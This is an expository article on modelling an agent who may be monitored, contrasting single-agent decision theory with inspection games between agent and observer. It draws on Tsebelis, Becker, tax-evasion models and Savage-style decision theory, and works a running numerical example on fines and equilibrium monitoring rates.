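# How to model an agent who may be monitored: as a single decision or as a game with the observer

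## The situation to be modelled, and three ways detection can depend on a choice

Most enforcement is partial. Tax authorities audit a fraction of returns, police patrol some roads on some nights, and ticket inspectors board a few of the trains. Anyone considering breaking a rule therefore faces only a chance of detection, a situation that economists, political scientists and game theorists have been modelling since the 1960s. Their models have an agent, such as a taxpayer, driver, firm or employee, who chooses whether, or how far, to break a rule, and an observer, such as a tax office, police force or employer, who may monitor the agent. The models differ in how they treat the observer. In some, the observer's behaviour is fixed. In others, the observer has aims and costs, and both parties make choices. This difference can change whether a model predicts that a heavier fine reduces offending.

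### The walker and the driver

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares two decisions. A walker without an umbrella must decide whether to go out when it may rain, and a driver in a hurry must decide whether to speed when the police may be nearby. The two problems appear to have the same structure. Each has two acts and two states of the world (rain or no rain, police or no police), and so four outcomes. The walker would rather go out if it stays dry and stay in if it rains, while the driver would rather speed if there are no police nearby and keep to the limit if there are.

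In decision theory, the study of how a single person should choose under uncertainty, the walker should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the person values it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the walker values a dry walk at 4, a wet one at −6, and an evening at home at 0 whatever the weather. With a 30 percent chance of rain, going out has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so the walker goes. With a 50 percent chance, it is −1, so the walker stays in. Going out and staying in have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 40 percent.

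The same arithmetic implies that a higher fine makes drivers speed less often. Tsebelis objects that the arithmetic works only if the states of the world do not depend on the act chosen. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms Tsebelis takes as the standard account of expected utility, made this assumption. It holds for rain, because staying at home does not change the weather, but not for the police, who prefer to enforce the limit when people break it and to save the effort when people keep it. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating such an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

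### Players, strategies and equilibrium

When each party's best choice depends on what the other will do, the situation is a game and the parties are its players. A strategy is a player's plan of action, a payoff is the utility a player gets from an outcome, and a best response is a player's best strategy given what the other does. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an authority, usually with limited resources, checks whether another party follows rules it may have an interest in breaking.

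Two players' best responses can form a cycle, so that whatever pair of choices they make, one of them would do better to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example with three bridges over a river. One is safe, one lies under a cliff where falling rocks hit 10 percent of those who cross, and one has cobras that bite 20 percent of those who cross. A traveller with no pursuer takes the safe bridge, or perhaps risks the rocks if the safe one is a day's walk away. A fugitive, however, faces an armed pursuer on the far bank who has to guess which bridge to watch. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will watch it, and the fugitive should risk the rocks instead. But the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, and the same problem arises for any bridge the fugitive settles on.

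The fugitive and the pursuer can each choose at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. The fugitive and the pursuer have no equilibrium in definite choices, but they do have one in mixed strategies. The probabilities in it are of a different kind from those in a weather forecast. A better forecast helps every walker and harms no one, but police would be worse off if they told drivers which roads they would leave unwatched tonight.

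Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, interpret the probabilities as the share of citizens who offend and the share of inspectors who inspect, so individual drivers need not be assumed to choose at random. The violation probability, v, can therefore stand for the chance that one agent breaks the rule or for the share of agents who do. The monitoring probability, q, is the chance that the observer looks or the intensity of the observer's monitoring.

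### Three routes from the choice to the chance of detection

The detection probability is the chance that the observer catches a given act, not just the chance that the observer looks. It depends on q and on the act. As Tsebelis's example of the driver shows, it can also depend on the agent's choice, unlike the chance of rain. It can depend on that choice in at least three different ways.

In the simplest case, detection depends on the choice because some violations are easier to see than others, whatever the observer decides. An American employer reports an employee's wages to the tax authority, while nobody reports what a householder pays a plumber in cash. The tax authority, the IRS (2024), consistently finds that compliance is higher where a third party reports the income, and higher again where the payer also withholds the tax. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates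 a $625 Billion Tax Gap* gives a net misreporting rate of only 1 percent in 2014–2016 for income with substantial reporting and withholding, such as wages and salaries. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the same organization, attributes $179 billion of the $381 billion that individuals were expected to underreport in income tax for 2022, or 47 percent, to income with little or no reporting. These figures fit the idea that people respond to visibility, but they do not isolate its effect, since withholding also removes the money before the employee can keep it.

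A model can represent an act's visibility with one extra quantity. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses λ for the probability that an inspection, if it takes place, catches a violator, so the detection probability is q × λ. The value of λ can vary from act to act. If the office audits a quarter of all returns, and an audit always finds hidden wages but finds hidden cash only one time in five, then hiding wages carries a 25 percent risk of detection and hiding cash a 5 percent risk, even though the office treats both taxpayers identically.

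The second way is for the act to leave a trace that the observer reacts to. Suppose an accounts office asks for receipts only when an expense claim looks unusually large, and that half of padded claims and a tenth of honest ones look that way. Then q is 50 percent for an employee who pads and 10 percent for one who does not. The act causes this difference, but only because the office chooses to follow up large claims. If it stopped, the difference would vanish. Political scientists describe legislative oversight in similar terms. A legislature can patrol the agencies under it, or it can wait for a "fire alarm", a complaint from citizens or interest groups, and look only then. Tsebelis also mentions economic sanctions, where one country decides whether to break a norm and another then decides whether to punish it.

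In the third relation, the act and the inspection are correlated because the observer anticipates the act, not because the act leaves a trace. Ticket inspectors may choose the last train on Saturday because they expect people to ride it without paying. A passenger who rides free mostly on such nights will meet inspectors more often when travelling without a ticket than with one. But buying a ticket this Saturday would not keep the inspectors off the train, because they chose it before the passenger reached the platform. Tsebelis illustrates this with Newcomb's paradox, in which a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A demon puts a million dollars in the closed box if it expects the person to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The contents are settled before the person chooses, so taking both boxes always adds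 a thousand dollars. But in a million earlier trials everyone has left with either a million or a thousand, which suggests that the demon is never wrong. It is disputed whether a rational agent should count such a correlation as a reason to act differently, and the answer determines which probability of detection belongs in the model.

Tsebelis does not separate reaction from anticipation, and this affects his own example. He argues that the police are more likely to enforce the law if people violate it, and concludes that the probability of enforcement given a violation differs from the unconditional probability. This correctly describes how the police respond to a change in driving habits, but it is not true of the equilibrium he goes on to compute. In that equilibrium, the driver and the police randomise independently, so a given driver is exactly as likely to meet a patrol when speeding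 as when not. The equilibrium probability of enforcement, q, depends on the drivers' incentives, not on what any one driver does on a particular occasion.

He addresses part of this difficulty in a footnote, granting that a reader may accept that the police respond to the public but deny that they respond to any individual member of it. He therefore treats the public as a single actor first, and later shows that the same equilibrium holds when each driver does whatever is currently best for that driver. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), which models speeding in Finland, also treats drivers as a group. In its model, the police have reason to keep enforcing while more than half of drivers speed and to stop when the share falls below half, although the real threshold might be 80, 30 or 15 percent, according to the study. A government setting the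 fine for all drivers therefore can't treat q as fixed, even though it is close to fixed for one driver on one evening.

### The running example

A single set of numbers will serve for all the models. The units are arbitrary; they could be hundreds of dollars.

| | Observer does not inspect | Observer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | agent 0, observer 0 | agent 0, observer −2 |
| **Agent violates** | agent +10, observer −20 | agent −30, observer −12 |

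The agent gains g = 10 from a violation and pays a penalty f = 40 if the observer catches it, for a net payoff of 10 − 40 = −30. An inspection costs the observer k = 2. A violation harms the observer by h = 20, and a catch is worth r = 10 to the observer, in recovered money or credit for the arrest. The observer's payoff in the bottom right cell is therefore −20 + 10 − 2 = −12. Until a later step changes this assumption, an inspection always catches a violation and never accuses an agent who complied, so the probability of detecting a violation is q.

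The payoffs in the table produce the same circle as at the bridges. If the observer does not inspect, the agent does better by violating (10 against 0). If the agent violates, the observer does better by inspecting (−12 against −20). Under inspection the agent does better by complying (0 against −30), and once the agent complies, the observer does better by not inspecting (0 against −2). The circle arises because the penalty exceeds the gain from violating and a catch is worth more to the observer than an inspection costs. Ishikawa and Fontanari impose the same two conditions. If the penalty is cut to 5, the circle disappears, because the agent then does better by violating even when inspection is certain, and the observer might as well inspect every time. Tsebelis allows for something like this among regulated firms, some of which may break the rules regardless and take their chances in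 court.

The harm h, which Ishikawa and Fontanari leave out, appears in both cells of the bottom row, so it cancels when the observer compares inspecting with not inspecting. Once a violation has happened, inspecting is worth r − k = 8 more than not inspecting, however large the harm. The harm gives the observer a reason to inspect only if inspecting can change what the agent does.

### Where the models come from

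Inspection games began with arms control. Avenhaus traces the first serious work on them to studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the first phase to 1961–1968, when the problem was how to inspect a ban on nuclear tests. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey how the method later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The economics of crime developed separately. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. Tsebelis's 1989 article brought the two traditions into conflict by arguing that, in equilibrium, a heavier penalty makes enforcement less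 frequent but doesn't change how often people offend.

### What a modeller has to settle

Five questions, taken in order, fix the form of a model.

1. *Does the observer choose?* A fixed speed camera does not, and a single-agent model, which takes the observer's behaviour as given, is enough for it even if some violations are easier to photograph than others. A transport company does choose. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that a lone inspector would collect plenty of fines from a public that mostly rode free, while a force large enough to check everybody would collect none.

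2. *Who moves first?* The two sides may choose without seeing each other's choice, the agent may act first and leave a trace, or the observer may announce a policy and be held to it, which is called commitment. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) the observer's ability to commit becomes relevant only when agents respond to monitoring, by offending if they expect its rate to fall below some threshold.

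3. *What does each side know?* An agent may know q, may have to guess it, or may see more than the observer intends. Avenhaus reports that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, which is one of his explanations for the missing revenue.

4. *How good is the test?* An inspection can miss a violation, and it can raise a false alarm, an accusation against an agent who complied. The agent may also pay to make a miss more likely.

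5. *Does the situation repeat?* An observer with three inspections to spend over a year has to decide when to use them, and the agent may be watching how many are left. In Avenhaus's models of inspections over time, the best schedule depends heavily on what the agent learns along the way.

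## Modelling the agent alone

To build a single-agent model, the modeller needs to know what the agent gains from a violation, what the agent loses if penalised, and how the chance of a penalty depends on what the agent does.

### The deterrence condition

Write p₁ for the chance of punishment after a violation and p₀ for the chance of punishment after compliance. Violating then has an expected utility of g − p₁f, and complying has one of −p₀f. The penalty deters the agent when violating is worth no more than complying, which rearranges to

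g ≤ f × (p₁ − p₀).

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two chances, and a high risk of punishment does not deter by itself. Suppose a warehouse docks the pay of everyone on the night shift whenever stock goes missing. Stock goes missing on 70 percent of nights when a particular worker is honest, because others steal, and on 90 percent when that worker steals too. With g = 10 and f = 40, stealing adds 0.20 × 40 = 8 to the worker's expected penalty, which is less than g, so stealing is worthwhile. If the warehouse instead caught thieves 30 percent of the time and never docked honest workers, stealing would add 0.30 × 40 = 12, which is enough to deter it. False alarms, which come into the model later, weaken deterrence for the same reason.

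In the running example, inspections make no errors, so p₁ = q and p₀ = 0. The condition becomes g ≤ qf, and the penalty of 40 deters violation once q reaches 10/40 = 0.25. With q fixed at 0.20, violating is worth 10 − 8 = +2, so the agent violates. If the penalty doubles to 80, the threshold for q falls to 0.125 and violating is worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the agent complies.

An inspection can be unpleasant even for someone with nothing to hide. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, quotes Adam Smith's complaint about "the frequent visits, and the odious examination of the tax-gatherers". If an audit causes the agent a loss of 3 in time and worry whatever it finds, then at q = 0.20 honest and dishonest agents each lose 0.6 on average, and the loss cancels out of the comparison. It no longer cancels when the act affects the chance of an audit. The accounts office described earlier queries half of padded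 expense claims and a tenth of honest ones, so padding a claim there adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the expected penalty.

The penalty can include punishments other than fines, which Becker converts into money. A prison term costs the offender the lost earnings plus whatever the offender would pay to avoid the restrictions, so the same sentence is usually a heavier penalty for someone who could earn more outside. The gain g is measured relative to the best lawful alternative, so a rise in lawful wages lowers it.

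### Certainty and severity

So far, doubling q and doubling f have had the same effect, because the agent cares only about their product. That is a special case. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, and f is the money value of the punishment. The function U converts money into utility, and its shape represents the agent's attitude to risk. For a risk-averse agent each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. For an agent who likes risk each adds more, and for a risk-neutral agent each adds the same.

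Raising the probability of punishment, p, by 1 percent reduces expected utility in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − f), the difference in utility between escaping and being punished. Raising the penalty, f, by 1 percent reduces it in proportion to f × U′(Y − f), the penalty multiplied by the slope of the utility curve at Y − f. If the agent is risk-averse, the curve between Y − f and Y is steepest at Y − f, so raising the penalty has the larger effect. Raising the probability has the larger effect on an agent who likes risk, because that agent's curve is flattest at Y − f.

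The table shows the size of the effect when the payoffs of the running example are money and the agent starts with 90. An agent who violates ends up with 100 if nobody inspects and 60 if somebody does. The table gives the sure gain or loss of wealth that the agent would find as good as violating. The risk-averse agent's utility is the square root of wealth, and the risk-lover's is its square.

| | q = 0.20, f = 40 | q = 0.40, f = 40 | q = 0.20, f = 80 |
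|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | +1.2 | −7.2 | −10.9 |
| Risk-neutral | +2.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Risk-loving | +3.4 | −3.7 | −0.1 |

The expected penalty is 16 in both of the last two columns. The risk-averse agent dislikes the rare heavy fine more than the frequent light one, while the risk-loving agent is almost indifferent between complying and facing the heavy fine.

Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, that belief implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. He cites early estimates from American state data on seven felonies, in which conviction rates usually had the larger effect. But inferring that offenders like risk depends on assuming, as the running example also does, that they keep the proceeds after paying the penalty. Suppose the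 observer also confiscates the gain of 10. At q = 0.20 and f = 40, violating is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. Doubling q lowers this to −10, while doubling f lowers it only to −8. This agent responds more to certainty despite being risk-neutral, because a higher q makes it more likely to lose the gain as well as to pay the fine.

### The case for high fines and rare monitoring

Becker's best-known policy argument starts from the fact that catching people costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Suppose that offenders are risk-neutral, so that the number of offences depends only on p × f. Society can then halve p, double f, and have the same number of offences with less spending on police and courts. Repeating the step saves further money, so the cheapest policy has p close to zero and f very large. In the running example, q = 0.25 with f = 40 just deters the agent, and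 inspections cost an average of 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 per agent. With q = 0.025 and f = 400, the agent faces the same expected penalty, and inspections cost 0.05. The argument is stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because trading a lower p for a higher f then also reduces offending.

Becker gives reasons to stop short of this extreme. If offenders like risk, the swap increases offending, and the best policy has a substantial p and a moderate f. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising f makes convictions harder to obtain. Society may also object to ruining the few offenders it catches while nearly everyone else who did the same thing goes free. English criminal law of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction, which Becker suggests was due to pressure to keep police spending down. Even then,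 courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser offences. An agent who knew this would base the calculation on the punishments courts actually imposed, rather than those in the statute.

Jeremy Bentham had similarly proposed that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker accepts this rule when p is fixed and only f can be chosen. When society chooses both, they often rise together with the seriousness of the crime, because it is worth spending more to catch murderers than car thieves and also punishing murderers more severely. American figures for 1960 fit this pattern, with higher conviction rates and longer prison terms for more serious felonies.

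### Tax evasion as the same problem

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. Rablen, writing on tax compliance, calls the resulting family of models "little more than a specific application" of Becker's analysis, though here the taxpayer chooses how much to hide as well as whether to cheat. As Sandmo restates the model, a taxpayer with true income W faces a tax rate t and leaves an amount e unreported. If the tax office does not find out, the taxpayer keeps (1 − t)W + te. If it does, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate θ, higher than t, on the hidden amount and keeps (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e. The taxpayer chooses e to maximise expected utility, given a fixed probability p of discovery.

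Hiding the first dollar pays if t > pθ, which is the deterrence condition with t as the gain per dollar and θ as the penalty per dollar. Attitude to risk does not affect this condition, because a tiny gamble carries almost no risk, but it does determine how much the taxpayer hides. A risk-averse taxpayer increases e until the danger of losing a larger sum outweighs the expected gain, and hides less if p or θ rises. A higher tax rate has an ambiguous effect because it makes each hidden dollar more profitable but also leaves the taxpayer poorer, and under Sandmo's assumptions poorer people take fewer risks.

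If θ is twice t, the condition implies that everyone with a chance of discovery below one half should hide some income. Realistic audit rates are well below 10 percent, but Sandmo gives several reasons why most people might still report honestly. For wages that an employer reports, p is practically 1 whatever the audit rate. Taxpayers may also overestimate the risk, and their decision depends on the probability they perceive. They may also care about more than money.

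Sandmo distinguishes two such non-monetary costs, which enter the deterrence condition differently. A bad conscience follows from the act itself, so it reduces the gain. In the running example, a bad conscience that costs the agent 3 makes violating at q = 0.20 worth 7 − 8 = −1. Social stigma follows only from discovery, so it adds to the penalty. A stigma of 15 raises f to 55 and makes violating worth 10 − 0.20 × 55 = −1. Both agents therefore comply at q = 0.20. If the observer stopped monitoring, violating would be worth 7 to the agent with a bad conscience and 10 to the one who fears stigma, so a modeller who wants to know how much honesty would survive without inspections has to measure each cost.

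### When the act changes its own visibility

Many violations come in sizes. A driver can exceed the limit by five or by fifty kilometres an hour, and a large excess is easier to notice. Let the agent in the running example choose a scale x between 0 (full compliance) and 1 (full violation). The gain is 10x. An inspection catches the violation with probability x², so a half-size violation is only a quarter as visible as a full one, and the detection probability is qx². The penalty for any detected violation is still 40. The agent's expected payoff is

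10x − 40qx².

The first term grows steadily, while the second grows slowly at first and then faster. The payoff peaks where another small increase in x adds as much expected penalty as gain, which is at x = g/(2fq), or at x = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. At q = 0.25 the best scale is 0.5, where the gain is 5, the expected penalty is 2.5 and the payoff is 2.5. Full violation at the same q has a payoff of 10 − 10 = 0.

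| q | f | Best scale x | Detection probability | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.625 | 7.8% | 3.125 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.25 | 3.1% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.25 |

An observer who relied on the yes-or-no model would set q at 0.25 and expect compliance, but would get violations at half scale. No penalty or rate of monitoring brings x to 0, because a very small violation is nearly invisible while its gain is still proportional to its size. Even with certain inspection and a penalty of 40, the agent violates at a scale of 0.125. This result depends on the assumption that the chance of detection rises in proportion to x². If it rose in proportion to x instead, the payoff would be x(10 − 40q), and the agent would violate fully below q = 0.25 and not at all above it.

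The detection column also shows that more monitoring can lead to fewer catches. When q rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the share of agents caught falls from 7.8 to 3.1 percent because they switch to smaller violations. With q = 0.25 and f = 40, agents commit half-size violations and 6.25 percent of them are caught. A full violation would carry a 25 percent risk, so it is worth 10 − 0.25 × 40 = 0. An analyst who treated detection as a fixed hazard would apply the 6.25 percent risk to a full violation and wrongly value it at 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

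### Why "caught" is the wrong state of the world

The analyst's mistake is an instance of a general problem in decision theory. Savage's assumption that states do not depend on acts means that, in a table with acts as rows and states of the world as columns, each column has one probability, which applies to every row. An agent worried about punishment may naturally divide the world into "caught" and "not caught". If "caught" means paying the penalty of 40, the running example gives this table:

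| | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | −40 | 0 |
| **Violate** | −30 | +10 |

Violating is better by 10 in both columns. Under the dominance principle, which follows from Savage's theory, an agent should prefer an act that does better in every state, so this agent should violate. The same would be true with a penalty of 8,000, so by this reasoning no penalty could deter anyone. Titelbaum warns in *Decision Theory* that the principle leads to very bad choices in some problems, and this is one of them. Using a single probability for the "caught" column sets p₁ equal to p₀ in the deterrence condition, so the right-hand side is zero whatever the fine.

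*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) explains when dominance is safe to use. The agent must be able to divide the world into states so that one act is better in every state and the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent chooses. The table above meets only one of these two conditions. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to repair such a model, and each has a drawback.

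### Choosing better states

The easiest fix is to replace the columns with "inspected" and "not inspected", because in the running example the agent's choice does not affect whether there is an inspection. Violating now gives −30 if inspected and +10 if not, complying gives 0 in both cases, and neither act dominates. Schmidtz and Wright use the same fix for smoking. If the states are "you will get cancer" and "you will not", smoking appears better in both, since it is enjoyable either way. If they are "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer", the apparent dominance disappears, and deciding to smoke cannot change which of these is true.

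When the observer reacts to the act, as the accounts office does, "inspected" is no longer a suitable state. The modeller can instead use states that specify what would happen under each act. For an expense claim there are four: the office would query the claim whether or not the employee padded it, only if it was padded, only if it was honest, or in neither case. Probabilities of 10, 40, 0 and 50 percent, respectively, reproduce the office's query rates of 50 percent for padded claims and 10 percent for honest ones. The employee's choice can affect whether the office queries the claim, but not which of the four states is true.

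*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) shows that this construction works for any decision by a single person. One drawback is that it can require many states. If the agent can violate at eleven scales, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, and may or may not be caught at each, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. The modeller also has to assign more probabilities than the decision requires. Probabilities of 5, 45, 5 and 45 percent for the four states of the expense claim would give the same rates and the same best choice.

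Schipper's main concern is a different problem. To derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, Savage needs preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states. In Schipper's smallest example, a person may own a firm or not and receives either $100 or nothing. There are four states and sixteen possible assignments, but only four of the assignments make sense. One of the others pays $100 in a state where, by definition, no available action yields $100. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly objects to ranking acts that the agent considers impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. If the theorist excludes these acts, choices provide much less evidence about beliefs. A 2018 result by Gaifman and Liu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, reduces the demand on preferences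 by recovering essentially Savage's theorem with only two acts whose outcome is the same in every state.

### Making the probabilities depend on the act

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 keeps the problematic columns but weights them by the probability of each state given each act. The modeller writes these probabilities in a second table alongside the table of utilities. In the running example, the probability of "caught" is 0.20 given a violation and 0 given compliance. Violating is then worth 0.20 × (−30) + 0.80 × 10 = 2, and complying is worth 0. These are the correct values, and they no longer depend on choosing the right columns. This is usually the most convenient form for applied work on deterrence, because p₁ and p₀ are conditional probabilities of this kind.

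Jeffrey's version has its own drawbacks. A conditional probability can reflect either an influence of act or inspection on the other or a mere correlation between them, and the difference matters when the observer predicts the agent. The theory also treats acts as propositions with probabilities, so agents have degrees of belief about what they will do. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that such probabilities make sense, while Joyce and Rabinowicz defended them. Without further assumptions, an agent's preferences do not generally determine a unique set of probabilities in this framework.

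The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni wanted to derive beliefs from choices, as Savage had, while allowing the agent to influence events. Economists call this influence moral hazard, after the policyholder who grows careless once insured. Drèze looked for evidence of it in when agents prefer to receive information. An agent who strictly prefers to learn the result of a lottery before an uncertain event is settled presumably has a use for the knowledge, the obvious one being to influence the event. His model represents such an agent as choosing the most favourable probability distribution from a set, without describing the actions that bring it about.

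*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) puts the actions into the model explicitly. The agent receives a signal, then chooses an action and a bet on its possible effects. In one of Karni's examples, the signal is a cholesterol test, the action is a diet, the effect is the patient's later health, and the bet is an insurance policy. Karni uses preferences over such plans to derive a separate probability distribution over effects for each action. In a model of enforcement, the action would be the scale of the violation, and the effect would be detection or escape. Drèze's approach takes the probabilities of the lotteries as given, while Karni's requires someone to observe the action, which is difficult when the action is an offence.

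### What an agent's choices reveal about the risk

Modellers who cannot ask agents for their estimate of q may try to infer it from behaviour. This is hard even in the simplest case, because the deterrence condition depends on q only through the expected penalty. Suppose that a risk-neutral agent violates whenever the gain is above 8 and complies whenever it is below. The agent's expected penalty is then 8, but this could be a 20 percent chance of losing 40, or a 10 percent chance of losing 80 because discovery would also bring disgrace.

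*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes the general form of this difficulty. If someone is willing to swap the two sides of any bet on an event, we usually conclude that they give it a probability of one half. But the same choices fit a belief of one third if money is worth twice as much to them when the event happens as when it does not. Savage's axioms do not rule out this second explanation. Drèze and Karni argued that the problem is solved when the agent can influence the event, because an agent who can change the odds reveals more by choosing them. Drèze even said that an event's subjective probability can be defined precisely only when the agent chooses that probability.

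Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, disputes both this solution and the common view that influence has no place in Savage's framework. He considers a manager who bets on whether a colleague will promote one of the colleague's employees. By advising the colleague in private, the manager can move the probability of promotion anywhere between one quarter and three quarters without giving anything up. An outsider sees the bets but not the advice. Suppose the manager values money in proportion to its amount. A bet that pays $100 if the promotion happens is worth $75, because the manager would advise for it, and a bet that pays $100 if it does not happen is also worth $75, because the manager would advise against it. If the probability were fixed, the two values would add up to $100. A sure $50, which is an equal mixture of the two bets, is worth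 less than either because the manager cannot raise its value by influencing the promotion.

This pattern of choices breaks Savage's axioms, in particular the rule that a comparison of two bets should not depend on states in which they pay the same. But the pattern is regular, and Baccelli can describe it completely in terms of bets on states. In a well-known model, a cautious agent judges every bet by the worst of several probability distributions. Reversing one axiom of that model gives a theory of agents who can influence events, such as the manager, who judges every bet by the best distribution. Baccelli limits his conclusion to describing observed behaviour. He does not claim that Savage's theory gives good advice to people who can influence events, and the table with the "caught" column shows how bad that advice can be.

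An outsider also can't tell from the manager's bets whether the manager can influence the outcome, because a powerless optimist who always assumes the most favourable odds would bet the same way. Likewise, someone who bets confidently against ever getting a speeding fine may intend to drive slowly or may just feel lucky. Baccelli argues that even if the bets identified a set of probabilities, each would describe what the agent expects after a particular action, and the observer could not work out from them what the agent believes about the world apart from those actions. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) adds that an act can change both the agent's probabilities and utilities in ways that cancel out, so choices may satisfy all of Savage's axioms even though the beliefs behind them depend on the act. A modeller who needs to know what agents believe about q therefore does better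 with evidence beyond their choices, such as what they say when asked.

### When a fixed monitoring rate is good enough

Despite these difficulties, the single-agent model leads an agent who knows the probabilities to the right choice, as long as the observer's rule stays the same while the agent compares acts. An automatic camera meets this condition, and so does an accounts office that follows a written rule for querying claims, even though inspection under that rule depends on the act. The model also suits an agent too small to affect the observer's policy, such as a taxpayer whose return does not change next year's audit budget.

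Keeping q fixed becomes a problem when the modeller adds up many such agents. In Becker's account of enforcement costs, convicting a given share of offenders costs more when there are more of them. Suppose a prosecutor can handle 50 cases a year. With 100 offenders the chance of conviction is 50 percent, and with f = 40 an offence is worth 10 − 20 = −10. With 500 offenders the chance falls to 10 percent, and an offence is worth 10 − 4 = +6. The probability changes with the number of offences even though the prosecutor's behaviour stays the same.

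q can also change because the observer chooses how often to inspect. At f = 80 and q = 0.20, the agent in the running example complies, so each inspection costs the observer 2 and recovers nothing, which gives the observer a reason to inspect less often. If inspection records show that monitoring fell after penalties rose, or rose after a wave of violations, the modeller has to include the observer's decision in the model instead of treating q as an input.

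## Modelling agent and observer as choosing at the same time

In the basic inspection game, the observer chooses how often to inspect, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. For example, a driver picks a speed without knowing where the patrols are, and the police assign patrols without knowing who will speed. As in the running example, the agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 40 if the observer catches it, while the observer loses 2 for each inspection and gains 10 for each catch.

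### Solving the game

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in the running example. Without inspections the agent violates, violations lead the observer to inspect, inspections lead the agent to comply, and compliance leads the observer to stop inspecting. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies. A player will randomise between two choices only if they have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would always take the better one. The modeller can therefore set the expected payoffs of one player's choices equal and solve for the other player's probability, which Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls the payoff-equating method.

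Inspecting lowers the observer's payoff by 2, and catching a violation raises it by 10. If the agent violates with probability v, inspecting gives the observer an average of 10v − 2 more than not inspecting, so the observer is indifferent when v = k/r = 2/10 = 0.20. If the observer inspects with probability q, the agent is indifferent when 10 − 40q = 0. This gives q = g/f = 0.25, the deterrence threshold from the single-agent model. In equilibrium, agents violate 20 percent of the time and the observer inspects 25 percent of the time.

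The observer's payoffs determine how often agents violate. If agents violated more than 20 percent of the time, the observer would do best to inspect every time, and agents would stop violating. If they violated less often, the observer would do best never to inspect, and every agent would violate. Only a rate of 20 percent makes the observer willing to inspect some of the time, rather than always or never.

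On 60 percent of occasions, the agent complies and the observer doesn't inspect. On 20 percent the observer inspects an agent who complied, on 15 percent a violation goes unnoticed, and on 5 percent the observer catches a violation. The agent's average payoff is 0, the same as from always complying. The observer's average payoff is −4, the same as from never inspecting while the agent violates on 20 percent of occasions.

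When the formulas do not apply, they give a result that cannot be a probability. With a penalty of 5, which breaks the circle, g/f is 2. Rasmusen notes that a result above one or below zero means either an arithmetic mistake or an equilibrium in definite choices. If an inspection cost 12, k/r would be 1.2, and the observer would never inspect.

The value of a catch, r, should include any harm that the catch undoes. In Rasmusen's version, a tax office gains 4 from either preventing or catching cheating, so catching a cheat recovers the whole loss. An audit costs C, honesty costs the taxpayer 1, and the fine is F. Taxpayers cheat with probability C/4 and the office audits with probability 1/F. If a catch in the running example undid half of the harm of 20, r would rise from 10 to 20 and v would fall to 0.10.

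### Doubling the penalty

When f rises from 40 to 80, q falls to 10/80 = 0.125, while v stays at 0.20 because f does not appear in k/r. The single-agent model gives a different answer.

| | f = 40 | f = 80, q held at 0.25 | f = 80, observer adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Monitoring probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Value of violating to the agent | 0 | −10 | 0 |
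| Share of agents caught | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |

The middle column could describe the first weeks after the change, when agents comply and the observer finds no violations. The observer then inspects less often, and once q falls below 0.125, agents again do better by violating. In the new equilibrium, agents violate as often as before and face half as many inspections.

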